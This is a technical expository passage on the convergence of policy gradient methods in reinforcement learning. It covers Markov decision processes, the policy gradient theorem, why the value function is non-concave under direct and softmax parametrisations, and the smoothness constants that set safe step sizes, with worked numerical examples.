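# Convergence of policy gradient methods without regularisation: non-concavity, non-smoothness and how proofs get round them

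## The objective and what a convergence proof needs

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from rewards. Policy gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning algorithms that describe the agent's behaviour, called its policy, by a list of adjustable numbers. They repeatedly work out the direction in which expected reward rises fastest and move the numbers a short way in that direction. Examples include REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, and two later methods that practitioners use to train neural networks, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

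Policy gradient methods were used in practice long before their convergence was well understood. When *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) appeared, the general guarantee was only that they reach a point where the gradient is zero. Whether such a point is the best policy, and how many updates it takes to get there, remained largely open. The difficulty is that expected reward is not a concave function of the parameters, so the standard theory of gradient ascent does not guarantee reaching the global maximum.

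### The decision process and its value

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set $\mathcal S$ of states, a finite set $\mathcal A$ of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ between 0 and 1 for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of then moving to state $s'$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability distribution over actions, $\pi(a\mid s)$. There is always a policy of this kind that is optimal even among policies that use the whole history, as Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

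The value of a policy from state $s$ is the reward it expects to collect, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\;\mathbb E\big[\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\big|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\,\big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how fast the weights decay. The weights add up to $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 100, and no policy can have a value above 100. Convergence bounds contain powers of the effective horizon. One bound in the 2019 paper by Agarwal and colleagues contains its sixth power, so moving from $\gamma=0.9$ to $\gamma=0.99$ multiplies the number of updates needed for the guarantee by a million.

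Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the definition with navigation on a grid. The agent earns a single reward of 1 when it reaches a goal. A policy that reaches it in $d$ steps has value $\gamma^d$, so the best policy takes the shortest path.

Almost every proof also uses two functions related to $V$. The Q function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi$. The advantage, $A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)$, measures how much better it is to take $a$ first than to follow $\pi$ from the start. In every state, the average advantage over actions drawn from $\pi$ is zero.

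An algorithm requires a single objective, so it maximises the average value $V^{\pi}(\mu)=\mathbb E_{s\sim\mu}[V^{\pi}(s)]$ over a starting distribution $\mu$ on states. The user may care about a different starting distribution, $\rho$. The two can differ because, by a classical result for these processes, a single deterministic policy $\pi^\star$ is optimal from every starting state. Its value is $V^\star$.

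### From policies to parameters

Deterministic policies form a finite set, so the objective has no gradient over them. Allowing random policies makes the set continuous. The simplest parametrisation is the direct one, where the parameters are the probabilities themselves, $\theta_{s,a}=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. These must be non-negative and sum to one in each state. A gradient step can break either rule, so the algorithm projects the result onto the nearest permitted point.

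The softmax parametrisation removes the constraint. Each action in each state has a real number $\theta_{s,a}$, its logit, and

$$\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\theta_{s,a})}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta_{s,a'})}.$$

With two actions and logits $\log 3$ and $0$, softmax gives probabilities 3/4 and 1/4. Finite logits never give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so a softmax policy can approach a deterministic one only as the differences between its logits grow without limit. Both parametrisations are tabular here because every state-action pair has its own parameter. A neural network instead computes the logits from weights that many states share.

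### The policy gradient theorem

How much a change of behaviour in one state matters depends on how often the agent is there. The discounted state visitation distribution records this:

$$d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s\mid \pi,\ s_0\sim\mu).$$

The discounted state-visitation distribution gives the share of discounted time that $\pi$ spends in each state $s$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares sum to one. Multiplying by $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the occupancy measure, the share of discounted time spent on each state-action pair. The value is the occupancy-weighted sum of rewards divided by $1-\gamma$, so it is linear in the occupancy measure. Any non-concavity or non-smoothness in the objective therefore comes from the map from policy parameters to occupancy measures.

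One might expect the gradient of the value to require the derivative of that map, which would be hard to obtain without knowing the transition probabilities. The policy gradient theorem removes the need:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\nabla_\theta V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)=\sum_{s}\sum_{a} d^{\pi_\theta}_\mu(s)\;\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

The policy gradient is an average, over the states and actions that the current policy produces, of the direction that makes each action more likely, scaled by that action's Q value. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues proved this in both average-reward and discounted form in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (2000), and stressed that the formula contains no derivative of the state distribution.

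The proof shows why that derivative disappears. Applying the product rule to $V(s_0)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_0)Q(s_0,a)$ gives one term containing $\nabla\pi$ and another containing $\nabla Q$. $Q$ is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. Rewards and transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so the second term is $\gamma\,\mathbb E[\nabla V(s_1)]$, the original problem one step later. Repeating the argument at $s_1$, $s_2$ and so on, and adding the discounted terms, produces the visitation distribution. The identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\nabla\log\pi$ then gives the stated form.

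For the direct parametrisation the formula reduces to

$$\frac{\partial V^{\pi}(\mu)}{\partial\pi(a\mid s)}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi}_{\mu}(s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

and for softmax to

$$(1-\gamma)\,\frac{\partial V^{\pi_\theta}(\mu)}{\partial\theta_{s,a}}=\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\;d^{\pi_\theta}_{\mu}(s).$$

Under softmax, the advantage can replace $Q$ in the policy gradient because the action probabilities in each state always sum to one. Their gradients therefore sum to zero, so subtracting $V(s)$ from every Q value leaves the policy gradient unchanged. Under the direct parametrisation, the partial derivatives are taken as if each probability could vary independently, so the gradients of the probabilities don't sum to zero and the replacement fails.

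The extra factor $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ can make the softmax gradient small even when the policy is poor. For example, in a problem with one state, $\gamma=0$, and two actions with rewards 1 and 0, the softmax derivative for the better action is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of picking it. At $p=0.01$ this is about 0.01, although the policy is nearly as bad as it could be. Under the direct parameterisation, the derivative is 1 for every $p$.

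### What smoothness and concavity each contribute

A differentiable function $f$ is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved:

$$\|\nabla f(\theta)-\nabla f(\theta')\|\le\beta\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

This puts a cap on curvature. It implies that $f$ never falls below its tangent plane by more than $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$. Substituting a gradient step $\theta'=\theta+\eta\nabla f(\theta)$ gives

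$$f(\theta')\ \ge\ f(\theta)+\Big(\eta-\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\Big)\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2 .$$

The bracket is positive for any step size $\eta$ below $2/\beta$ and largest at $\eta=1/\beta$, where each update gains at least $\|\nabla f\|^2/(2\beta)$. So smoothness supplies a safe step size and steady improvement. It also forces the gradient to die out, since the value has a ceiling and cannot go on gaining for ever. Jamieson, in *Policy Gradient Methods, the NPG, CPI & TRPO*, completes the argument by adding up the gains over $T$ updates:

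$$\min_{t<T}\big\|\nabla V^{(t)}(\mu)\big\|^2\ \le\ \frac{2\beta\,\big(V^\star(\mu)-V^{(0)}(\mu)\big)}{T},$$

where $V^{(t)}$ is the value after $t$ updates. This is the standard stationary-point guarantee. The bound concerns the smallest gradient met along the way, but because the squared gradients have a finite sum, the whole sequence of gradients also tends to zero. At $\gamma=0.99$ the starting gap can be as large as 100, so pushing the gradient norm below 0.01 may take up to two million times $\beta$ updates.

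A stationary point is one where no small permitted change improves the objective to first order. With softmax logits, this means the gradient is zero. With direct parameters, the gradient is rarely zero because Q values are usually positive, and the condition is instead that $(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_\pi V^{\pi}(\mu)\le 0$ for every policy $\bar\pi$.

Concavity supplies what is missing. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph, that is, if

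$$f(\lambda\theta+(1-\lambda)\theta')\ge\lambda f(\theta)+(1-\lambda)f(\theta')\quad\text{for all }\lambda\in[0,1].$$

For a differentiable $f$, an equivalent condition is that the graph lies on or below each of its tangent planes, $f(\theta')\le f(\theta)+\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}(\theta'-\theta)$. If the gradient at $\theta$ is zero, this becomes $f(\theta')\le f(\theta)$ for every $\theta'$, so $\theta$ is a global maximiser. More generally, the gap between $f(\theta)$ and the best value is at most $\|\nabla f(\theta)\|$ times the distance from $\theta$ to the optimum, so a small gradient is also informative.

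The value function is not concave in the policy parameters, under either softmax or direct parameterisation. For instance, if a reward requires the right choice in two successive states, the value is a product of two probabilities, which is not concave. Smoothness alone therefore does not guarantee that a stationary point is the best policy. It could be a suboptimal local maximum or a saddle point, where the value rises in some directions and falls in others.

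Sutton and colleagues proved that the gradient tends to zero for policies with bounded second derivatives and step sizes that shrink slowly enough, though they described this as convergence to "a locally optimal policy". Their result is weaker than that, because a saddle point also has zero gradient but is not locally optimal. Proofs outside the standard setting often still establish only this much. For example, *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026), which applies policy gradients to learning distributions, proves convergence to a stationary point and presents this as the best one can hope for in such a non-convex problem.

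A small gradient can also wrongly suggest convergence long before the policy reaches a stationary point. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) tracked a softmax policy on a two-state process, starting from a policy that spent 80% of its time in state $i$ and 20% in state $j$. As the policy learned to stay in $i$, it visited $j$ less often, which slowed learning in $j$, and the share of time in $j$ fell as low as $10^{-7}$. Average reward stayed almost flat throughout, although better behaviour was available.

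### Comparing a policy with the best one

To replace concavity, a proof needs some other route from local information to the global gap. The structure of the decision process offers one in the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in the same paper. For any two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ and any starting state $s_0$,

$$(1-\gamma)\,\big(V^{\pi}(s_0)-V^{\pi'}(s_0)\big)=\sum_{s}\sum_{a} d^{\pi}_{s_0}(s)\;\pi(a\mid s)\;A^{\pi'}(s,a).$$

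The gain from switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ is exactly the expected discounted sum of the advantages of $\pi'$ over the states and actions that $\pi$ produces, however far apart the policies are. The proof is again a recursion. If $\pi$ chooses the first action and $\pi'$ chooses the rest, the value changes by the expected advantage at $s_0$. The rest of the gain is $\gamma$ times the expected gain at the next state.

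Put the optimal policy in the place of $\pi$ and the current policy in the place of $\pi'$, and the lemma gives the gap itself:

$$V^\star(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi^\star}_{\rho}(s)\sum_a\pi^\star(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a).$$

The gradient contains the same advantages, but it weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, while the gap weights each state by how often the optimal policy does. A state that the current policy never reaches contributes nothing to the gradient, even if the whole gap comes from that state.

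The distribution mismatch coefficient measures the possible discrepancy:

$$\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_{\rho}}{\mu}\right\|_\infty=\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^\star}_{\rho}(s)}{\mu(s)}.$$

The coefficient has $\mu$ in the denominator, rather than the current policy's visits, because $\mu$ stays fixed while the policy changes. Every policy spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its discounted time in state $s$, since the first step alone accounts for that much. The ratio of the optimal policy's visits to the current policy's visits is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the coefficient at every iteration. With 1,000 states and a uniform $\mu$, the coefficient is at most 1,000. If $\mu$ gives no weight to a state that the optimal policy visits, the coefficient is infinite and any bound that contains it is vacuous.

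This is why people often train from a spread-out $\mu$ even when they care only about one start. Kakade and Langford suggested choosing $\mu$ using prior knowledge of which states good policies visit. The agent must be able to restart from states drawn from $\mu$, which is possible in a simulator but not in a single irreversible run. In the tabular case, optimising for $\mu$ instead of $\rho$ loses nothing, because $\pi^\star$ is optimal for both. In a restricted policy class, however, the best policy under $\mu$ may do badly under $\rho$.

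Gradient domination, the main substitute for concavity, combines these pieces into an inequality that bounds the optimality gap by the size of the gradient times a factor that includes the mismatch coefficient.

### Exact gradients and the original objective

Most of the sharp results assume exact gradients, that is, the true gradient of the objective rather than an estimate from sampled runs. Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, make this assumption throughout to isolate the optimisation problem. It is realistic enough for a small process with known transition probabilities, because $V^{\pi}$ and $d^{\pi}_\mu$ can be computed by solving linear equations. Its main use is to diagnose slow convergence, since sampling noise cannot be the reason an algorithm is slow with exact gradients.

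The assumption hides large difficulties. Kakade and Langford describe a chain of 50 states with the goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three actions lead left and one leads right. An agent choosing uniformly at random needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal from the left end, and until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. Even in easier problems, noise slows the guaranteed convergence to a stationary point. If the estimates have variance $\sigma^2$, Jamieson's bound on the squared gradient gains an extra term of order $\sigma/\sqrt T$.

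The other common simplification is to change the objective by adding a regulariser to the value, a term meant to make the problem better behaved. The usual choice is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, multiplied by a strength $\tau$. Regularisation often speeds up convergence, but Cen and Chi note that entropy does not generally make the objective concave unless $\tau$ is unreasonably large, so the proofs still need another argument.

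The regularised optimum is also a different policy from $\pi^\star$, because the entropy term rewards randomness in addition to the original reward. *Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (2026) treats performance on the original objective as a key criterion for judging an algorithm, and bounds the loss from optimising the regularised objective by a quantity proportional to the regularisation strength $\tau$ and to the effective horizon. A guarantee for the regularised problem therefore carries over to the unregularised one only up to that loss, and driving the loss to zero requires shrinking $\tau$, which gives up some of the benefits of regularisation.

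## Why the value function is not concave in the policy

The value function is non-concave for two separate reasons. The dynamics of the process multiply the probabilities of successive choices, and softmax makes each probability a nonlinear function of its logits. Chen, Šiška and Szpruch (2026), in *Global Linear Convergence of Entropy-Regularized Softmax Policy Gradient Beyond Tabular MDPs*, list the two separately when they explain why convergence theory for softmax policies came so late. The direct parametrisation involves only the multiplication, so it is the easier place to start.

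### A reward that needs two right choices

Consider a process with two states in which the agent has a decision to make. In the first state, action $a$ leads to the second state, and any other action ends the episode with nothing. In the second state, action $a$ pays 1, any other action pays 0, and the episode ends either way. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of choosing $a$ in the first and second states. The reward comes one step late, so the value from the first state is

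$$V=\gamma\,p\,q .$$

The gradient with respect to $(p,q)$ is $(\gamma q,\gamma p)$, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is

$$\nabla^2V=\begin{pmatrix}0&\gamma\\ \gamma&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The Hessian of this value function has eigenvalues $\gamma$ and $-\gamma$ everywhere. A concave function's Hessian has no positive eigenvalues, so the value function is not concave. The eigenvalue $\gamma$ corresponds to the direction $(1,1)$, in which both probabilities rise together. Along $p=q=t$ the value is $\gamma t^2$, which curves upwards. In the direction $(1,-1)$, which has eigenvalue $-\gamma$, one probability rises as the other falls, and along $p=t$, $q=1-t$ the value $\gamma t(1-t)$ curves downwards.

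The value function also violates the definition of concavity. The policy $(0,0)$ has value 0 and the policy $(1,1)$ has value $\gamma$, so a concave function would be at least $\gamma/2$ at their midpoint. The midpoint policy, which chooses each action with probability $1/2$ in each state, has value only $\gamma/4$.

At $(0,0)$ the gradient is zero, although no policy has a lower value. Changing either choice alone gains nothing, because the agent earns a reward only if it reaches the second state and then succeeds there. Changing both helps, but only to second order, so moving to $(0.01,0.01)$ gains $0.0001\gamma$. Gradient ascent that starts exactly at $(0,0)$ therefore stays there.

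Starting near $p=q=0$ is much less harmful than starting exactly there in this small example. The value is $\gamma$-smooth, so a step size of $1/\gamma$ is safe, and each update then replaces both $p$ and $q$ by $p+q$, capped at 1. From $p=q=0.001$, both probabilities double at each update until they reach the optimum, $p=q=1$, at the tenth.

Now let a share $m$ of episodes start in the second state. The objective becomes

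$$V(\mu)=(1-m)\,\gamma\,p\,q+m\,q .$$

The objective's derivative in $q$ is $(1-m)\gamma p+m$, which is at least $m$, so no policy with $q<1$ is stationary when $m>0$. At $q=1$, the derivative in $p$ is $(1-m)\gamma$, which is positive for $\gamma>0$ and $m<1$, so the only stationary point is the optimum $(1,1)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, raising $m$ from $0$ to $0.1$ changes the gradient at $(0,0)$ from $(0,0)$ to $(0,0.1)$, so the algorithm can leave that point.

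The objective is still not concave, because its Hessian has eigenvalues $\pm(1-m)\gamma$, or $\pm0.81$ with these numbers. Restarting in the second state removed the bad stationary point but left most of the curvature.

### The general form

For any finite process, let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under $\pi$, with entries $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)P(s'\mid s,a)$, and let $r_\pi$ be the vector of expected immediate rewards, with entries $\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)r(s,a)$. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so $V^\pi=r_\pi+\gamma P_\pi V^\pi$, and solving for $V^\pi$ gives

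$$V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi=\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^tP_\pi^t\,r_\pi .$$

Both $P_\pi$ and $r_\pi$ are linear in the action probabilities, so the non-linearity comes from the inverse $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$. When the inverse is expanded as a series, the term for the reward $t$ steps ahead is $\gamma^t P_\pi^t r_\pi$. It has $t+1$ factors that depend on the policy, one for each choice leading to the reward and one for the choice that earns it. In the two-state example, only the $t=1$ term is non-zero, and it equals $\gamma pq$.

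*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) uses Cramer's rule, which solves linear equations by determinants, to write the infinite sum as a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, with denominator $\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)$. It also shows that if two policies differ in at most $k$ states, the value along the straight line between them is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most $k$.

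With $k=1$ the value is a ratio of linear functions, and there is a way to see this without determinants. Hold the policy fixed in every state except $s$. After taking action $a$ in $s$, the agent collects some expected discounted reward $R_a$ before it next returns to $s$. Let $F_a$ be the expected value of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the time until that return, with $F_a=0$ if it never comes back. Neither number depends on the probabilities in $s$, because the agent is elsewhere in the meantime. Hence $V(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,(R_a+F_aV(s))$, and

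$$V(s)=\frac{\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,R_a}{1-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,F_a}.$$

From any other state $s_0$, the value is $R_0+F_0V(s)$, where $R_0$ and $F_0\ge0$ are the same quantities for the journey from $s_0$ to $s$. So changing the policy in one state never raises the value from some starting states while lowering it from others. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) proves this as part of its line theorem. By this theorem, the value functions of all policies that agree everywhere except in $s$ form a line segment, and one end is at least as good as the other from every starting state. Each end is the value function of a policy that acts deterministically in $s$.

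A ratio of linear functions with a positive denominator also has a derivative of constant sign along any straight line, so it rises throughout, falls throughout or stays flat. If no small change to the policy at $s$ improves $V(s)$, then no large change does either, as long as the policy at the other states stays fixed.

That is weaker than concavity. Dadashi and colleagues give the example of a state in which leaving pays 1 and staying pays 0. If the agent leaves with probability $x$, the value is

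$$\frac{x}{1-\gamma(1-x)},$$

which is concave in $x$. At $\gamma=0.9$, leaving with probability 0.1 already secures 0.53 of a possible 1, because the agent gets another chance at every step. Swap the rewards, so that staying pays 1 at each step and leaving pays 0. If the agent stays with probability $y$, the value is

$$\frac{y}{1-\gamma y},$$

which is convex. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is 0 at $y=0$ and 10 at $y=1$, but only 0.91 at $y=1/2$, where a concave function would be at least 5. A long run of rewards requires the agent to make the same choice correctly again and again, so one state can produce the multiplication that took two states in the earlier example. The general rule is that shifting probability to a better action in $s$ raises the value along a convex curve if that action has the larger $F_a$, roughly meaning that it brings the agent back sooner or more surely, and along a concave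 curve if it has the smaller $F_a$.

When two policies differ in two or more states, the value may not even be monotonic as one policy blends into the other. Dadashi and colleagues plotted cases in which it is neither linear nor monotonic. A small example shows how far the value can fall between two policies. In the first state, action $a$ leads to a left-hand state and action $b$ to a right-hand state. Action $a$ gives a reward of 1 on the left, action $b$ gives a reward of 1 on the right, and every other choice gives 0. The policy that always chooses $a$ and the policy that always chooses $b$ are both optimal, with value $\gamma$. The policy halfway between them has value $\gamma/2$, because it chooses correctly only half the time in whichever state it reaches.

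Yet the value stays at $\gamma$ along a path between these two optimal policies. The policy that goes left first changes to act correctly on the right, which it never visits. It then shifts from left to right in the first state, which doesn't affect the value because it now acts correctly in both corridors. Finally, its behaviour on the left deteriorates, which has no effect because it no longer goes there. More generally, Dadashi and colleagues proved that any two value functions are connected by a chain of policy changes at single states, each of which moves the value function along a straight line segment.

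### The bend that softmax adds

The earlier one-state problem, with $\gamma=0$ and two actions that pay 1 and 0, has no dynamics. Under the direct parametrisation its value is simply $p$, the probability of the better action, and a straight line is concave. Under softmax, with $z$ the better action's logit minus the other's,

$$V=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{d^2V}{dz^2}=p(1-p)(1-2p).$$

The value is a sigmoid function of $z$, convex where $p<1/2$ and concave where $p>1/2$. It is 0.018 at $z=-4$ and 0.5 at $z=0$, so a concave function would be at least their average, 0.26, at $z=-2$, but the value there is only 0.12. The slope is greatest at $p=1/2$ and shrinks towards zero as the policy nears the optimum, which governs the rate of convergence.

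The bend arises because averaging two sets of logits takes the geometric mean of the two sets of probabilities and rescales it to sum to one, whereas the expected reward in a single state is linear in ordinary averages of the probabilities. With three actions the difference can be large. If they pay 1, 0.9 and 0, the logits $(4,-4,0)$ put nearly all the probability on the best action and give a value of 0.98, while $(-4,4,0)$ favour the second-best and give 0.88. Their midpoint $(0,0,0)$ is the uniform policy, which has a value of 0.63 because it gives the worthless action a third of the probability, compared with little at either end.

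Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* that expected reward can be non-concave in the logits of a single state. Their Proposition 1 uses rewards $(1,\,0.9,\,0.1)$ and compares the logits $(0,0,0)$, which give each action probability $1/3$, with $(\log9,\log16,\log25)$, which give probabilities $(9,16,25)/50$. Averaging the two sets of logits takes the square roots of 9, 16 and 25, so the midpoint policy is $(3,4,5)/12$. Its expected reward is $14200/24000$, while the average for the two endpoints is $14216/24000$. The gap is less than a thousandth, but a concave function could not fall below that average at all.

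Lemma 3.1 of Agarwal and colleagues uses one process to show non-concavity under both parametrisations. A reward $r$ again requires the right action in two successive states, so the value is $r$ times the product of two probabilities, up to a discount factor that all policies share. Logit differences of $\log3$ make both probabilities 3/4 and the value $9r/16$. Differences of $-\log3$ make both probabilities 1/4 and the value $r/16$. Midway between these two policies, the logits are equal and both probabilities are 1/2, so the value is $r/4$, which is less than the average of the two endpoint values, $5r/16$.

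Because of the symmetry, the average of 3/4 and 1/4 is 1/2, so the same three policies work whether one averages logits or probabilities. The sigmoid's curvature cancels between the two endpoints, so the $r/16$ shortfall comes entirely from the product. The example of Mei and colleagues has only one state and therefore no product, so its shortfall comes entirely from softmax. Chen and colleagues note that adding entropy to the objective does not restore concavity in general, even with one state.

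### Non-concavity without bad local maxima

Whether the objective is concave depends on the coordinates as well as on the problem. As Milosevic and Scherf (2025) recall in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, maximising reward is a linear program over occupancy measures, so both kinds of curvature disappear in those coordinates.

Even in the policy coordinates, a function can be non-concave without having a suboptimal local maximum. The sigmoid, for example, is convex for negative inputs and has no stationary point. The value $y/(1-\gamma y)$ of staying in a rewarding state is convex, and its only stationary point is the best policy, $y=1$. Müller and Montúfar describe the stationary points for fully observed processes in general as global maxima under mild conditions. Under the direct parametrisation, the argument starts from a single state. If a policy is not optimal, some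 action has positive advantage in some state, and moving probability to that action in that state alone improves the value from there without lowering it from any other state.

The conditions matter, chiefly the requirement that the starting distribution give every state some weight. Return to the process that needs action $a$ twice, with $\gamma=0.9$ and every episode starting in the first state, and let leaving the first state pay 0.45 at once. The value is now

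$$V=0.9\,pq+0.45\,(1-p).$$

Any policy with $p=0$ and $q<1/2$ is a local maximum with value 0.45, half the optimum. Going on to the second state lowers the value while the agent acts badly there, and changing how it acts there has no effect while it never reaches that state. If some episodes start in the second state, $q$ rises, going on becomes worthwhile, and these local maxima disappear.

Partial observation can create traps that a spread-out start does not remove. Suppose that in the two-corridor process the agent cannot tell the three states apart and so must use the same probability $p$ of action $a$ in all of them. Let the prize on the right be 1/2 instead of 1. From the first state the value is

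$$V=\gamma\left(p^2+\tfrac12(1-p)^2\right),$$

which has a local maximum at $p=0$ worth half as much as the best policy, $p=1$. With $\gamma=0.9$ and episodes starting equally often in each of the three states, the objective still falls as $p$ leaves 0, at a rate of 0.13, and $p=1$ is still worth twice as much. Müller and Montúfar's degree bound accounts for the difference. Changing the agent's response to one observation changes its behaviour in every state that produces that observation, so with $k$ such states the value is a ratio of polynomials of degree up to $k$. The guarantee that it only rises or only falls along a line holds for $k=1$.

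## When the objective is smooth and when it is not

In tabular problems, the objective always has a finite smoothness constant, although it is often so large that the permitted step sizes are tiny. When the state space is continuous and the dynamics are unstable, the objective may have no such constant, or even no gradient.

### Why the constant grows with the cube of the horizon

Agarwal and colleagues derive the constant by moving the policy's parameters a distance $\alpha$ in some direction and differentiating twice. Let $P_\alpha$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between state-action pairs, and let $M=(I-\gamma P_\alpha)^{-1}$, so that $Q=Mr$. Each row of $M$ sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so multiplying a vector by $M$ enlarges its largest entry by at most that factor. With primes for derivatives in $\alpha$,

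$$\frac{d^2Q}{d\alpha^2}=2\gamma^2\,M P'_\alpha M P'_\alpha M r+\gamma\,M P''_\alpha M r .$$

The cube comes from the first term, which contains $M$ three times. That term adds up the effects that changing the policy at two different moments has on all later rewards, and each of the three sums over time contributes a factor of the effective horizon.

If the probabilities in any state change by at most $C_1$ in total per unit of $\alpha$, and their second derivatives add up to at most $C_2$, the second derivative of the value is at most

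$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big(C_2+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,C_1^2\Big).$$

Under the direct parametrisation, $C_1=\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}$ and $C_2=0$, so the smoothness constant is $2\gamma|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)^3$ and the safe step is $(1-\gamma)^3/(2\gamma|\mathcal A|)$. Under softmax, $C_1=2$ and $C_2=6$, so the constant is at most $8/(1-\gamma)^3$ and the safe step is $(1-\gamma)^3/8$. The softmax step is $1.25\times10^{-4}$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $1.25\times10^{-7}$ at $\gamma=0.99$. For a one-state problem with $\gamma=0$, Mei and colleagues proved in 2020 that the softmax objective is 5/2-smooth, which permits a step of 0.4, about three million times larger than the softmax step at $\gamma=0.99$.

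Under the direct parametrisation, the value function can have curvature of this order. In the earlier example, where staying gives reward 1 and leaving gives reward 0, a policy that stays with probability $y$ has value $y/(1-\gamma y)$, whose second derivative is $2\gamma/(1-\gamma y)^3$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is about 2 million at $y=1$, which is half the general bound for two actions, but only about 15 at $y=1/2$.

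Under softmax the same problem is much gentler. If $z$ is the logit for staying minus the logit for leaving, the value becomes

$$V=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z-h)}},\qquad h=\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ this is an ordinary sigmoid, stretched to a height of 100 and shifted by 4.6. Its curvature in the logits never exceeds 19, so a step of 0.05 would be safe. The general bound on curvature is 8 million because it has to cover every process with the same discount factor, and here it makes the step 400,000 times shorter than necessary.

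A short step is also not always necessary when the curvature is real. In the direct version of the same problem, projected gradient ascent with the prescribed step of $2.5\times10^{-7}$ takes about 2.7 million updates to go from $y=0$ to $y=1$. With a step of 2 it takes one update, because the gradient always points towards staying and the projection keeps the policy from passing $y=1$.

*Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (Liu, Li and Wei, 2024) proves that, with exact gradients, both projected policy gradient and softmax policy gradient converge to the optimal value for any constant step size. The proofs bound the improvement in each state directly from the update rule, without relying on smoothness.

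In a state $s$, the softmax update multiplies the probability of each action by $\exp(c\,\pi(a\mid s)A^\pi(s,a))$, where $c>0$ grows with the step size, and rescales. Actions with positive advantage gain weight relative to those with negative advantage, so the average advantage, which was zero under the old policy, cannot become negative under the new one. By the performance difference lemma, the value then cannot fall from any starting state, however long the step. The step-size limit of $(1-\gamma)^3/8$ therefore comes from the method of proof.

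### Curvature that varies with the parameters

A single smoothness constant has to bound the curvature everywhere, including at points the algorithm never goes near. In *Leveraging Non-uniformity in First-order Non-convex Optimization*, Mei, Gao and colleagues (2021) replace the constant with a function $\beta(\theta)$ and call the property non-uniform smoothness. Their simplest example is $x^4$, whose second derivative $12x^2$ is unbounded but is zero at the minimum.

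For softmax with one state, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue in absolute value is provably at most $3\|\nabla V\|$. With two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0, direct calculation lowers the constant from 3 to $\sqrt2$. So wherever the gradient is small, the curvature is also small, and a long step is safe. In a run with three actions whose rewards were 1, 0.8 and 0.1, ordinary gradient ascent spent a long time on a plateau near a suboptimal policy. The curvature closely followed the size of the gradient and was close to zero both on the plateau and near the optimum.

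This suggests dividing the gradient by its own length, so that every update moves the logits the same distance $\eta$. One difficulty is that the gradient may grow along the way, which would make the local constant too small. Mei and colleagues show that for $\eta<1/3$ it grows by a factor of at most $1/(1-3\eta)$. At $\eta=1/6$ it can at most double, so the curvature along the step is at most $6\|\nabla V\|$, and the update gains at least

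$$\frac{\|\nabla V\|}{6}-\frac{6\|\nabla V\|}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{36}=\frac{\|\nabla V\|}{12}.$$

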